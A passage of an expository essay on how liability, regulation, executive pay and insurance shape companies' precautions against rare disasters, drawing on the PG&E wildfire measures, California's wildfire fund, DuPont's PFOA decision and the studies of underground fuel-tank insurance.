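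Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, estimated how well each measure worked. They used records from 2015 to 2019, before PG&E had made much use of these measures, to predict the daily chance that a tree would start a fire on each of 767 circuits. Then they compared circuits and days with similar predicted risks but different protection.

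| Measure | Reduction in fires from trees touching lines | Cost to PG&E | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-trip settings | 82% on high-risk days | $150 million a year | 6 to 7 million customer-hours of outages a year |
| Extra tree clearing | 48% on high-risk days | $250,000 a mile | Trees grow back |
| Burying lines | 100% (assumed) | $3 million a mile | Slow to build |
| Power shutoffs | 100% while the power is off (assumed) | $100 million a year | About 12 million customer-hours of outages a year |

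Without these measures, trees touching PG&E's lines in high-risk areas would have started about 4.5 times as many fires in 2022 and 2023. Fast-trip settings accounted for about 80 percent of the improvement. The estimate for tree clearing is much less certain, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 3 to 73 percent.

Warner and colleagues also compared the cost of each measure per building saved. Fast-trip settings were by far the cheapest. Combining them with shutoffs on the worst days still cost less than burying lines, and extra tree clearing cost the most. Including the harm from outages, fast-trip settings cost about $230 million a year, or roughly $9,000 a mile. Burying lines costs about eight times as much, at $75,000 a mile each year over a 40-year life, even before financing, and prevents only about a fifth more fires on a dangerous day. Warner and colleagues estimate that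 PG&E could match the safety benefit of its plan to bury 10,000 miles of line while burying little or none, and save about $30 billion.

The fast-trip estimate comes from comparing years before and after PG&E introduced the settings, because PG&E switched them on everywhere at about the same time. The comparison is limited to equally dangerous days, so weather is an unlikely explanation, but other improvements at PG&E may account for part of the drop. The study is also better evidence about ordinary fires than about disasters. Only about 0.5 percent of the fires PG&E's equipment starts grow beyond 10,000 acres, and the Camp Fire alone accounts for two-thirds of the buildings lost. That fire began with broken hardware on a transmission line, while the study covers trees touching local lines.

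The study also doesn't test whether liability was the reason PG&E acted, but the utility's choice of measures is suggestive. A regulated utility earns a profit on money it invests in equipment but not on most running costs. Warner and colleagues cite research finding that regulators often set the return on shareholders' money 1 to 5 percentage points too high. If shareholders put up half of a $30 billion burial program, one extra point would initially earn them $150 million a year. So a utility may want to bury lines whether or not it fears a fire. Fast-trip settings offer little such profit, yet PG&E adopted them across its high-risk area within about a year, probably in part because it feared another bankruptcy and faced pressure from regulators.

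PG&E still made serious mistakes. In 2020 a court-appointed monitor found that the company had not been clearing trees around its most dangerous lines first. Southern California Edison, the utility for much of the region around Los Angeles, also changed its practices after its equipment started the Woolsey Fire in November 2018. The fire cost the company about $4 billion. *The Current State of Wildfire Liability in California* (Zurcher, 2020) reports that Edison then replaced more than 500 miles of bare wire with insulated wire.

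### Who paid for prevention

Customers pay for most of this work through their electricity bills. California's power prices are the second highest in the country, after Hawaii's, and *Burn Rate* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, describes wildfire as a major driver of retail rates.

Customers also bear the cost of outages. A utility that leaves the power on during a windstorm risks billions in damages, while one that turns it off loses some sales and receives complaints, so utilities have a reason to turn the power off too often. The Manhattan Institute's *Electricity shutoffs help utilities prevent wildfires* (2020) describes shutoffs as cheap insurance for shareholders that cost customers far more than the fires they were likely to prevent. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed chance of another Camp Fire, which nobody knows well. *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire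 Risk* (Vilgalys, 2023) found that two of the three big utilities used shutoffs more often in poorer areas.

Shavell's model assumes that a firm pays for its own precautions. If customers pay instead, even a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may take too much care, because precautions cost its shareholders almost nothing.

### The wildfire fund

Lawmakers feared that other utilities would follow PG&E into bankruptcy, so in July 2019 California created a wildfire fund of about $21 billion. Shareholders and customers each provide half. A utility pays the first $1 billion of claims from a fire, normally through insurance, and the fund pays the rest. If the CPUC later finds the utility was careless, the company must repay the fund.

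To get the fund's full protection, a utility needs an annual safety certificate, which requires an approved fire-prevention plan, a safety committee on its board, and executive pay linked to safety. The CPUC presumes that a certified utility acted reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. The law also barred utilities from earning a profit for shareholders on the first $5 billion they invested in fire safety.

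The amount a careless utility must repay is also limited. PolicyRisk's *California SB 254* puts the limit at 20 percent of the shareholders' investment in the utility's power lines, minus recent repayments, which is about $4 billion for Edison. If the CPUC found Edison careless, its shareholders would repay about $4 billion whether the fire did $20 billion or $30 billion of damage. The limit works much like the liability caps for offshore drilling and nuclear power, but it doesn't apply if the utility had no safety certificate or knowingly disregarded safety.

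A September 2025 law, SB 254, added a second account of up to $18 billion for later fires, again funded by both shareholders and customers. It bars shareholders from profiting on another $6 billion of safety investment. It also requires prevention plans to state the cost of each fire avoided, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Enacts New Electric Transmission Financing Programs* (2025). That should make it harder for a utility to justify burying a line where changing a circuit-breaker setting would be enough. But each company's share of the contributions is fixed, so becoming safer doesn't reduce what it pays in.

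### The Eaton Fire

The legislature extended the fund because of a fire that could empty it. In January 2025 the Eaton Fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. County investigators concluded in August 2026 that the fire started with electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison transmission tower. Edison's chief executive had earlier told investors that no other viable explanation had appeared.

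The line had been idle since 1971. According to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026), Edison argued that strict liability did not apply because a line unused for so long no longer served the public. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the claim, and a trial is due in late January 2027. Edison had spent heavily on the local lines that start most fires, but if the investigators are right, it could have prevented this one by taking down the idle line.

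Edison has also offered to pay victims directly. Its offers had passed $750 million by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). But in October, Dixon reported in *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (2026) that only a fraction of survivors had used the program.

Meanwhile, the utilities sought to change the law. The fund's administrator had proposed replacing strict liability with negligence, as Nossaman's *California Earthquake Authority Weighs In on Inverse Condemnation* describes. In August 2026 Governor Newsom proposed to cap damages for pain and suffering and limit what insurers and local governments could recover from utilities. Lawmakers rejected these ideas, according to Halvorsen's *California Lawmakers Block Newsom's Utility Liability Cuts as Wildfire Bills Stack Up* (2026).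 A compromise bill that Newsom and the utilities opposed then died without a vote on the last day of the session.

Utility shares fell sharply when Newsom's package collapsed and rose when the compromise died (Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026)). In September Edison asked for a special session to limit future liability, and its chief executive said that uncertainty was adding hundreds of millions of dollars to borrowing costs (Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026)). In November Court, writing for a consumer group that opposes the utilities, publicized a presentation in which PG&E urged state senators to limit shareholders' liability (*LA Times Reports PG&E and Edison Have Secret Thanksgiving Surprise* (2026)).

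### Oregon, Hawaii and the new state limits

Utilities elsewhere had seen what happened to PG&E, but The Hamilton Project (2024) found that most had taken no visible steps, even basic ones, unless they had caused a costly fire themselves. In September 2020 PacifiCorp left its lines on during a windstorm in Oregon, although a neighboring utility shut off power near Mount Hood. In 2023 a jury found PacifiCorp grossly negligent, and it has since agreed to pay more than $2 billion in settlements. Its parent, Berkshire Hathaway, could afford any plausible award but doesn't have to pay because its liability is limited.

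Hawaiian Electric had no power shutoff program when one of its lines started the fire that destroyed Lahaina in August 2023 and killed 102 people. It introduced one in July 2024. The settlement with victims was about $4 billion, roughly what the company had been worth before the fire, and Hawaiian Electric agreed to pay about half. The others paying include a large landowner accused of letting its vegetation become dangerous.

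Outside California, victims generally have to prove negligence, and several states have recently made that harder or limited damages. Stanford Law School's *The Laws That Hold Utilities Liable for Wildfires are Changing* describes the main approaches:

| State | Protection for utilities |
|---|---|
| Utah | Not negligent if it completed the work its fire plan required in the area |
| Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming | Courts presume it was not negligent if it followed its plan, but victims can prove otherwise |
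| Texas | Not liable if it followed its plan and was not negligent |
| Kansas | Punitive damages capped at $5 million per claim |
| Arizona | Punitive damages only for intentional or outrageous conduct |
| New Mexico (failed) | Total damages capped at $2 million per fire for some cooperatives |

Insurers object that these laws weaken the incentive to prevent fires, but whether they do depends on the utility's plan. A utility that can't pay for a disaster has more reason to take a specific precaution if that frees it from liability, as in Shavell's analysis of negligence. Utah's rule could work this way if regulators demand the right precautions. But in North Dakota plans are voluntary and no regulator reviews them, so a utility could gain protection by promising very little.

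### Why liability had a better chance here

Wildfire liability is unusually likely to change how a company behaves. The losses were recent and repeated, and power equipment started nine of California's 20 most destructive fires. Investigators can often trace a fire to a particular tower within months, and under strict liability that is nearly enough to make the utility pay for damaged property. A utility therefore has far less chance of escaping liability than an asbestos manufacturer had.

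Engineers also knew how to reduce the risk, and fast-trip settings did so cheaply. *Contributing Factors, Responsibility, and Liability in California's Wildfire Disasters*, an article in *Resources*, argues that strict liability gives utilities little incentive because eliminating the risk would be prohibitively expensive. Burying every line in California would indeed cost more than $750 billion, according to the case study *Safety standards on California utilities*, but a company can have reason to reduce a risk without eliminating it. The article's stronger objection is that if utilities pay for everything, homeowners and land managers have less reason to clear flammable material.

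Regulators let utilities recover reasonable safety spending from customers, so precautions cost shareholders little, whereas an oil or chemical company has to pay for its own. Utilities also have fewer ways to avoid the risk, because they have to serve their territory and can't easily sell dangerous lines to a poorer company or move them into a subsidiary with few assets. Their main alternative is lobbying, which they have used.

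## Do managers ignore remote disasters, or count them and accept them?

BP, TEPCO and PG&E each failed to take a fairly cheap precaution. Each had tens of billions of dollars to lose, so limited assets can't explain the failure, but the managers' position might. Managers may expect to leave before anything goes wrong, treat a small chance of disaster as no chance at all, or judge, correctly, that shareholders do better if the company takes the risk.

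The right remedy depends on why managers run the risk. Higher damages have no effect on a manager who thinks the probability of a disaster is zero, and little effect on one who will have retired before the claims arrive. They should change the decision of a manager who weighs the expected liability, unless the company expects to escape the claims.

There is good evidence that managers give up long-term value for short-term results, and some evidence that this injures workers. The evidence that managers neglect small probabilities is less direct. The best-documented case of a risk that was probably profitable to take is DuPont's 1984 decision to keep releasing a toxic chemical used to make Teflon.

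### Managers who will have left

A chief executive may stay for only five or ten years, but how much this matters depends on the hazard. If a precaution costs money every year and lowers that year's risk, a manager who stays five years bears both the cost and the risk for those five years, so a short stay makes no difference. It does matter when the cost comes before the benefit. An executive who approves a sea wall that lasts 40 years, and leaves after five, is there for an eighth of the protection. If a chemical causes disease 30 years later, the executive will have left before the disease appears. A founder who controls the company and expects to stay, as at some AI companies, has less reason to be short-sighted.

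Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 finance executives what their companies would do if quarterly earnings looked likely to miss a target. About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, and about 55 percent said they would delay a new project, even if that meant a small loss in value.

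Another question described a project that would return 16 percent at a company whose cost of capital was 12 percent. If the company would still meet analysts' forecast, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If the project would push earnings 10 cents a share below the forecast, the chance fell to 59 percent. Seventy-eight percent of the executives would give up some value to make earnings smoother, though most would give up only a little.

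Only about a tenth of the executives approached took part, and what people say they would do in a hypothetical quarter may differ from what they do. The question about spending also grouped maintenance with advertising, so a company that would cut advertising might still keep up its maintenance. But executives have little reason to exaggerate how much value they would sacrifice. Many told Graham and colleagues that they were choosing the lesser evil, because investors severely punish even a small earnings miss.

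Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts, which are the most likely to have strained to do so, with rates at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. In data from 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at the first group of companies and one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After allowing for other differences, injury rates were 5 to 15 percent higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast than in other periods.

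Injuries rose along with workloads and with cuts in discretionary spending. Busy periods alone wouldn't explain the link with spending cuts, though they could raise both profits and injuries without anyone neglecting safety. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the authors' own summary, adds that the pattern was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, in heavily unionized industries, and at companies with large government contracts, which a bad safety record can put at risk. Even managers under pressure to hit a target seem to take more care when injuries are expensive. But managers see these costs every year, and they get no such regular reminder of a remote disaster.

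Analyst coverage may even improve safety. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. Those companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. Analysts' forecasts may tempt a company to cut corners just before it reports earnings, but their scrutiny may help the rest of the time.

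### Treating a small chance as no chance

*Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) reviewed research on how managers think about risk. It found that they were "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability, whereas a manager in an economic model multiplies each possible loss by its probability. Managers paid most attention to critical performance targets. They also distinguished sharply between taking risks, which they saw as part of the job, and gambling.

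In a later book, Zur Shapira wrote that executives imagined scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and cared strongly about avoiding especially dangerous outcomes. In experiments, most managers gambled to avoid falling short of a target, but many became cautious when the possible loss was ruinous. This suggests that managers can take a disaster seriously when somebody describes it to them. They may give no thought to one that nobody has described, whatever its probability, as seems to have happened at Macondo.

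Howard Kunreuther, an economist at the Wharton School, found a similar pattern among households when he surveyed Americans in areas prone to floods and earthquakes in the 1970s. Many had no insurance, even where the government subsidized it. People often bought a policy after a disaster and dropped it after a few quiet years. Large companies have engineers and risk managers that households lack, so this is only suggestive about firms. But many electric utilities also did little about wildfires until they had caused one.

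A disaster is also evidence about the risk, though, so acting only after one doesn't necessarily show neglect. Suppose a utility thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its lines cause a catastrophic fire once every 1,000 years on average, and a 10 percent chance that they cause one every 20 years. It would then estimate the chance of a fire at about 0.6 percent a year. If a fire happens the next year, the higher rate becomes much more likely to be the true one, and a sensible estimate rises to about 4 percent. That increase may justify precautions that weren't worth buying before.

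This can't fully explain the utilities' behavior, because PG&E's fires gave other companies with similar equipment evidence of their own risk. Some of those companies may have had good reason to think their territory was safer, but neglect is a more likely explanation for those that skipped even basic steps.

If managers do neglect small probabilities, a yearly cost should influence them more than the threat of damages. The Texas drillers had to fund a bond or pay a premium at each renewal, however safe they believed their wells were.

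### DuPont's decision in 1984

DuPont made the Teflon in the jaw implants that led it to abandon that market. To produce Teflon, it used a chemical called PFOA, which it also called C8, at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of internal documents from later lawsuits to work out what the company knew and whether polluting paid. (This is Roy Shapira, a law professor, and not the Shapira who wrote with March.)

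By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical built up in human blood and did not break down. In 1981, after its supplier 3M reported birth defects in rats, DuPont monitored seven pregnant workers. Two of the babies had eye or nostril defects, and the company moved its female workers out of the PFOA unit. It did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

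In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water around the plant and found PFOA in it. That May, senior executives met to choose among three options:

1. Stop using PFOA, which the medical and legal departments favored. Managers thought this would put profits of $100 million to $200 million a year at risk.
2. Keep using it and build an incinerator to reduce emissions. A memo on the meeting put the cost at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.
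3. Keep using it without an incinerator.

They chose the last option, and the company went on to more than double production.

This was plainly a bad decision for society. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm at $369 million in 1984 dollars, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest and no environmental damage. The incinerator would have cost $18.8 million over its life.

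The calculation was different for DuPont's shareholders, because it depended on how much the company would have to pay and when. The next table lists the company's main payments up to 2017. The last column shows their value discounted at 9.8 percent, the 1984 US Treasury bill rate that Shapira and Zingales use.

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with local residents over drinking water | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
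| Health study and medical monitoring for the same residents | 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| Settlement with the EPA for withholding information | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 personal injury claims | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |
| Total | | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total liability to $100 million, so an $18.8 million incinerator that would have prevented it was worth buying only if DuPont thought it had more than a 19 percent chance of having to pay. They think executives would have put the chance lower, and conclude that polluting may well have been the best choice for shareholders.

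The threat of liability failed to deter DuPont because the company had a good chance of escaping it and because the payments were so far in the future. Limited assets were not a cause, since DuPont could have paid this bill.

### What the DuPont result depends on

The conclusion depends most on the chance of getting caught. Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont paid only because of four unlikely events. The residents' lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files. DuPont's staff wrote frank emails without realizing that a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team spent settlement money on a study of 65,000 people, which gave independent scientists the data to link PFOA to disease. If each event had an even chance, the chance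 of all four was about 6 percent.

But that is the chance of DuPont getting caught by this one route. A different lawyer, a regulator or a whistleblower might also have exposed it. Five independent routes, each with a 6 percent chance, would together give a chance of more than 25 percent, enough to make the incinerator worth buying. Better evidence that companies could expect not to get caught comes from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that admitted to risks they had not reported. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

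Interest rates matter almost as much. They were unusually high in 1984, which made distant payments look small. At 4 percent interest and 2 percent inflation, the same payments would have been worth about $390 million in 1984, and running the incinerator until DuPont gave up PFOA in 2013 would have cost about $23 million. The incinerator would then have paid for itself if the chance of liability was above 6 percent. A shorter delay has a similar effect. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if DuPont had expected to pay ten years sooner, the break-even chance would have been 7.4 percent.

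Some of their other assumptions make the incinerator look too attractive. They assume it would have prevented all the liability, although DuPont had been releasing PFOA since 1951 and the chemical does not break down. If the incinerator had prevented only half the liability, the break-even chance would have been 38 percent. Their calculation also leaves out any damage to DuPont's reputation, which would make the incinerator more attractive. Later claims make little difference to the result, because another $1 billion paid in 2023 would have been worth only about $26 million in 1984.

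Nothing in the documents shows that executives made this calculation. The memo recorded a consensus that the chemical "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure", and left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales argue that executives expected a large bill, because insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue". But they date that phrase to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another, so the phrase may not reflect what anyone thought at the meeting. The executives may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or they may not have thought hard about a danger that nobody outside the company knew of. In 1991, DuPont chose not to learn more. Its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

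The executives also had little to fear personally. By the time the national press took an interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched press coverage up to 2015 and found no criticism of the executives involved in the decision. DuPont's choice could therefore have come from a far-sighted view of the company's interests or from short-sighted managers, and it is impossible to tell which from this case.

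The DuPont case shows that longer managerial horizons would not always be enough. An executive who cared about shareholders 30 years ahead, and knew exactly what DuPont would pay if caught, could still have decided against the incinerator.

### How executives' pay changes the risks they take

Companies often try to lengthen managers' horizons by paying them in shares or options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $50. If the share rises to $80, the option is worth $30. If the share falls to $40, the option is worth nothing, just as it would be if the company collapsed. An executive with options therefore loses no more on them in a catastrophe than in a mediocre year. Options protect executives from the worst outcomes much as limited liability protects shareholders. But they also give executives more to lose when the share price is high, so their overall effect isn't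 obvious in theory.

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2011) tested the effect in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking* by studying firms after the discovery that a chemical their workers had handled causes cancer. The same kind of news had led some firms to buy unrelated businesses. It came as a surprise, so boards could not have designed executives' pay with it in mind.

Exposed companies made their cash flow steadier, but the size of the change depended on executives' pay. Where the chief executive's wealth moved closely with the share price, cash-flow volatility fell by about half a standard deviation (a common measure of spread), compared with about a fifth of one where the connection was weaker. Executives whose options gained most from a volatile share price did not reduce volatility. On balance, options made executives less inclined to protect the company. According to the version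 of the study published in 2013, boards also reduced executives' exposure to the share price after such news.

These results show that pay affects how executives respond to a remote liability, though the response was again financial. Executives with different pay might also have differed in other ways, but Gormley and colleagues found that company size, debt and outside governance did not explain the pattern.

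Paying executives in shares instead of options would remove one distortion but leave a larger one. In the earlier example, a company with $10 billion to lose can halve a 1 in 1,000 annual risk by spending $30 million a year. An executive who owns 1 percent of the company would bear $300,000 of that cost each year to avoid $50,000 in expected losses, and so, like every other shareholder, turns the precaution down.

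Boards can also tie pay directly to safety, but they have to choose a measure that reflects the risk of disaster. Transocean paid bonuses for low injury rates in the year its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.

### Making executives pay later, or pay back

A company can hold back part of an executive's pay for some years and cancel it if something goes wrong. British and European regulators imposed such rules on banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Deferring pay addresses the problem of managers who leave early, but the deferral has to last as long as the hazard takes to appear. If DuPont had held back its executives' 1984 bonuses for ten years, it would have paid them in full in 1994, before anyone outside the company suspected PFOA was dangerous.

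It is also a weak incentive when the hazard is remote. Suppose an executive would forfeit $20 million if a disaster happened in the next ten years, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year. Halving that risk would reduce the executive's expected loss over the decade by about $100,000. A risk-averse executive would value the reduction more highly, but a bonus for hitting this year's profit target could easily outweigh it.

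Under a clawback, an executive has to return pay already received. American stock exchange rules require companies to recover some executive pay if they have to correct their accounts, whether or not the executive was at fault. An oil spill or an explosion doesn't trigger these rules, and they might make safety slightly worse. The executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues said they would rather cut real spending than adjust the accounts, and one explained that auditors can question an accounting choice but not an ordinary business decision. A rule that penalizes only bad accounting gives managers another reason to meet their targets by postponing maintenance. A clawback for disasters would avoid this problem, but it would do no more than deferred pay to discourage managers from taking a remote risk.

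Personal liability can threaten executives with much more than lost pay, including prison. But the judgment-proof problem remains, because no individual can pay for a catastrophe, as the case against TEPCO's former executives showed. Guilt is also hard to prove in a large company, where each person knows only part of what happened. Even Bilott concluded that no single person or decision was responsible for the PFOA in the water. Severe penalties for executives or companies also give people more reason to hide evidence. One of DuPont's lawyers held workshops for employees on what not to write down about PFOA.

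Shapira and Zingales put more hope in directors' existing duty under American company law to set up a system that reports serious legal and safety risks to them, and to respond to its warnings. For years shareholders almost never won cases for breach of this duty, but courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have become more willing to hear them. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents. If a risk is central to the business, judges may now treat a lack of records as a sign that directors failed to look. This makes it harder for directors to defend themselves by saying they didn't know about a risk, whether they deliberately avoided learning of it or merely neglected to check.

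Law firms now advise boards to discuss such risks regularly and record what they decide. We don't know whether plants or airliners have become safer as a result. The duty requires directors to pay attention, but doesn't require them to buy a precaution that would cost shareholders more than it saves them. In 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to see company documents, which will make these cases harder to bring.

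These measures would have little effect on a company that rightly expects to escape liability. To deter such companies, Shapira and Zingales propose rewarding employees who report pollution. The United States already does this for fraud against the government, where a successful whistleblower can receive 15 percent of the penalty. PFOA came to light partly because a 3M employee reported concerns to the regulator. No one at DuPont did, and one employee later admitted to keeping quiet because their family depended on the paycheck.

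They would also charge companies compound interest on damages, so that a company gains nothing by prolonging a lawsuit. About 16 years passed between the first public reports about PFOA and the largest settlement. Interest that runs only from the time a claim arises would not make up for the earlier decades, when the company knew about the hazard and its neighbors did not.

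## Do insurers make firms safer against rare disasters?

A manager who ignores a remote disaster still has to pay this year's insurance premium. If the premium falls when the company becomes safer, a precaution saves money now, however small the manager thinks the risk is. An insurer can also charge for covering harm that the company itself could never pay for. In principle, insurance could correct managers' neglect of remote risks as well as the judgment-proof problem.

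Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make firms safer. The best evidence that they do comes from fuel tanks at gas stations, where leaks are common, fairly cheap, and easy to predict from the age of the tank. Insurers have done much less to reduce hacking and misconduct by executives, which are harder to predict, and they usually refuse to cover most of the loss from a catastrophe.

### A yearly bill for a remote loss

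In the running example, a company with $10 billion to lose can spend $30 million a year to halve a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of harm. The table shows what the precaution would save the company under different kinds of insurance, if insurers charged only enough to cover expected claims.

| Insurance | Premium without the precaution | Premium with it | Company's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
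| None | None | None | $5 million |
| $100 billion, priced by risk | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion, same price for everyone | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing |
| $500 million, priced by risk | $0.5 million | $0.25 million | $5.25 million |

The company buys the precaution only if it has full cover at a price that reflects its risk. Full cover at a flat price gives it even less reason to take care than no insurance would, which is the moral hazard problem. A $500 million policy makes little difference, because a disaster would still take everything the company owns. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had at least $50 billion of cover priced by risk.

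A company would not voluntarily buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe, since most of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on victims. But companies do have reasons to buy smaller policies. Beatty, Gron and Jorgensen (2005), in *Corporate risk management*, describe product liability as a small chance of a large loss that a company's other income is unlikely to offset. Claims over a dangerous product also drive customers away, so the company's income falls just when it has to pay.

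Insurers have tools besides price. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways insurers act like regulators, including choosing whom to cover, writing conditions into the contract, advising on safety and paying for research. A deductible, the first part of a loss that the customer must pay, gives customers a reason to avoid small accidents but little reason to prevent disasters. With a $100 million deductible, halving the risk would save the company in the example only $50,000 a year. Inspections and conditions could do more, because an insurer can refuse to renew a policy unless the company installs a particular valve.

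Car insurance can make drivers less careful or more careful. Trout cites work by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers. But in another study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30 percent safer.

### Are insurers private regulators?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) is the best-known argument that insurers make firms safer. It argues that insurers are sometimes better than governments at collecting the information needed to set safety standards, and could give people better incentives to meet them. A shorter version published by the Cato Institute adds that government regulators are not paid for performance. A favorite example is car insurers, which tested how well cars protected people in crashes long before the federal government did, and lobbied for compulsory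 airbags.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers rarely make anyone safer than they would be without insurance. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care, and in their view most of what insurers do only limits that effect. Competition makes it harder for insurers to do more. As Trout recounts their argument, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower premium without having paid for the improvement. Competition also weakens an insurer's threat to refuse cover. The fertilizer company in West, Texas, lost one insurer because it had not corrected hazards, but it found another.

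Abraham and Schwarcz are right to compare insured companies with uninsured ones, rather than good insurance with bad. But moral hazard matters less when a company can't pay for the harm anyway. For the company in the example, flat-price insurance would remove only $5 million a year of incentive to prevent a disaster, while full cover priced by risk would add $45 million. Their objection about moral hazard is stronger for a company that could pay for the whole disaster, because flat-price insurance would then remove $50 million a year of incentive.

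### Leaking fuel tanks

Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Most of the tanks were at gas stations, and many stations were small businesses that could not have paid for a bad leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide the coverage. Owners typically paid about $100 a tank each year, whether the tank was new fiberglass or old bare steel, and a gasoline tax paid the rest.

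By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared what happened in the three states.

Private insurers charged much more to cover dangerous tanks. In 1997 a station with three new fiberglass tanks paid between $825 and $1,350 a year, depending on the insurer. For three unprotected steel tanks from 1975, one insurer charged $3,800, another charged $5,610 and a third refused coverage. Yin and colleagues calculate that replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums and cost the owner roughly $2,700 from spending the money sooner.

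| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules required owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But the rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to private insurance, which they estimate prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

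That estimate may be too high, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 instead of 2.56. On that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

The pattern of the decline in leaks also suggests that prices mattered. Stations closed at about the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leaking more often. This difference accounts for about half of Michigan's extra drop in leaks compared with Illinois. The other half came from stations that stayed open, which cut the number of tanks they used by 16 percent, while similar stations in Illinois made almost no change.

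Some Michigan owners may have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because owners risked a fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report a leak, and regulators required a check for leaks whenever an owner closed or replaced a tank. A more serious limitation is that the study includes only one state that switched, so another change in Michigan at about the same time could explain part of the result. Yin and colleagues call for similar studies of the nine states that later closed their own funds.

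The study is strong evidence that owners respond to premiums based on risk. It doesn't settle the dispute over private regulation, because it compares two kinds of insurance and includes no uninsured stations. It also provides little evidence about disasters, because the average leak cost only $125,000 to clean up. Trout cites it as evidence that insurance reduces catastrophic pollution, but elsewhere defines a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 million.

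### Executives and hackers

Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs and settlements when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders. An insurer that may have to pay for fraud or neglect has a reason to watch how the company is run. But according to Trout's summary of *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that insurers often failed to take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct.

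Executives may not want that kind of supervision. They help choose the policy, which protects them personally, but the company pays the premium, so they have little reason to pick an insurer that would interfere. The insurance also weakens the effect of directors' duty to oversee serious risks, since an insurer may pay much of the settlement if they neglect that duty.

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and other computer failures. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) reports that the first cyber insurers carried out hands-on security assessments, but that competition for customers later led them to rely on light questionnaires. Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded that insurers seemed to know no more about reducing customers' risk than they had in the late 1990s (quoted in Carrier Management, 2022).

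Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give several reasons:

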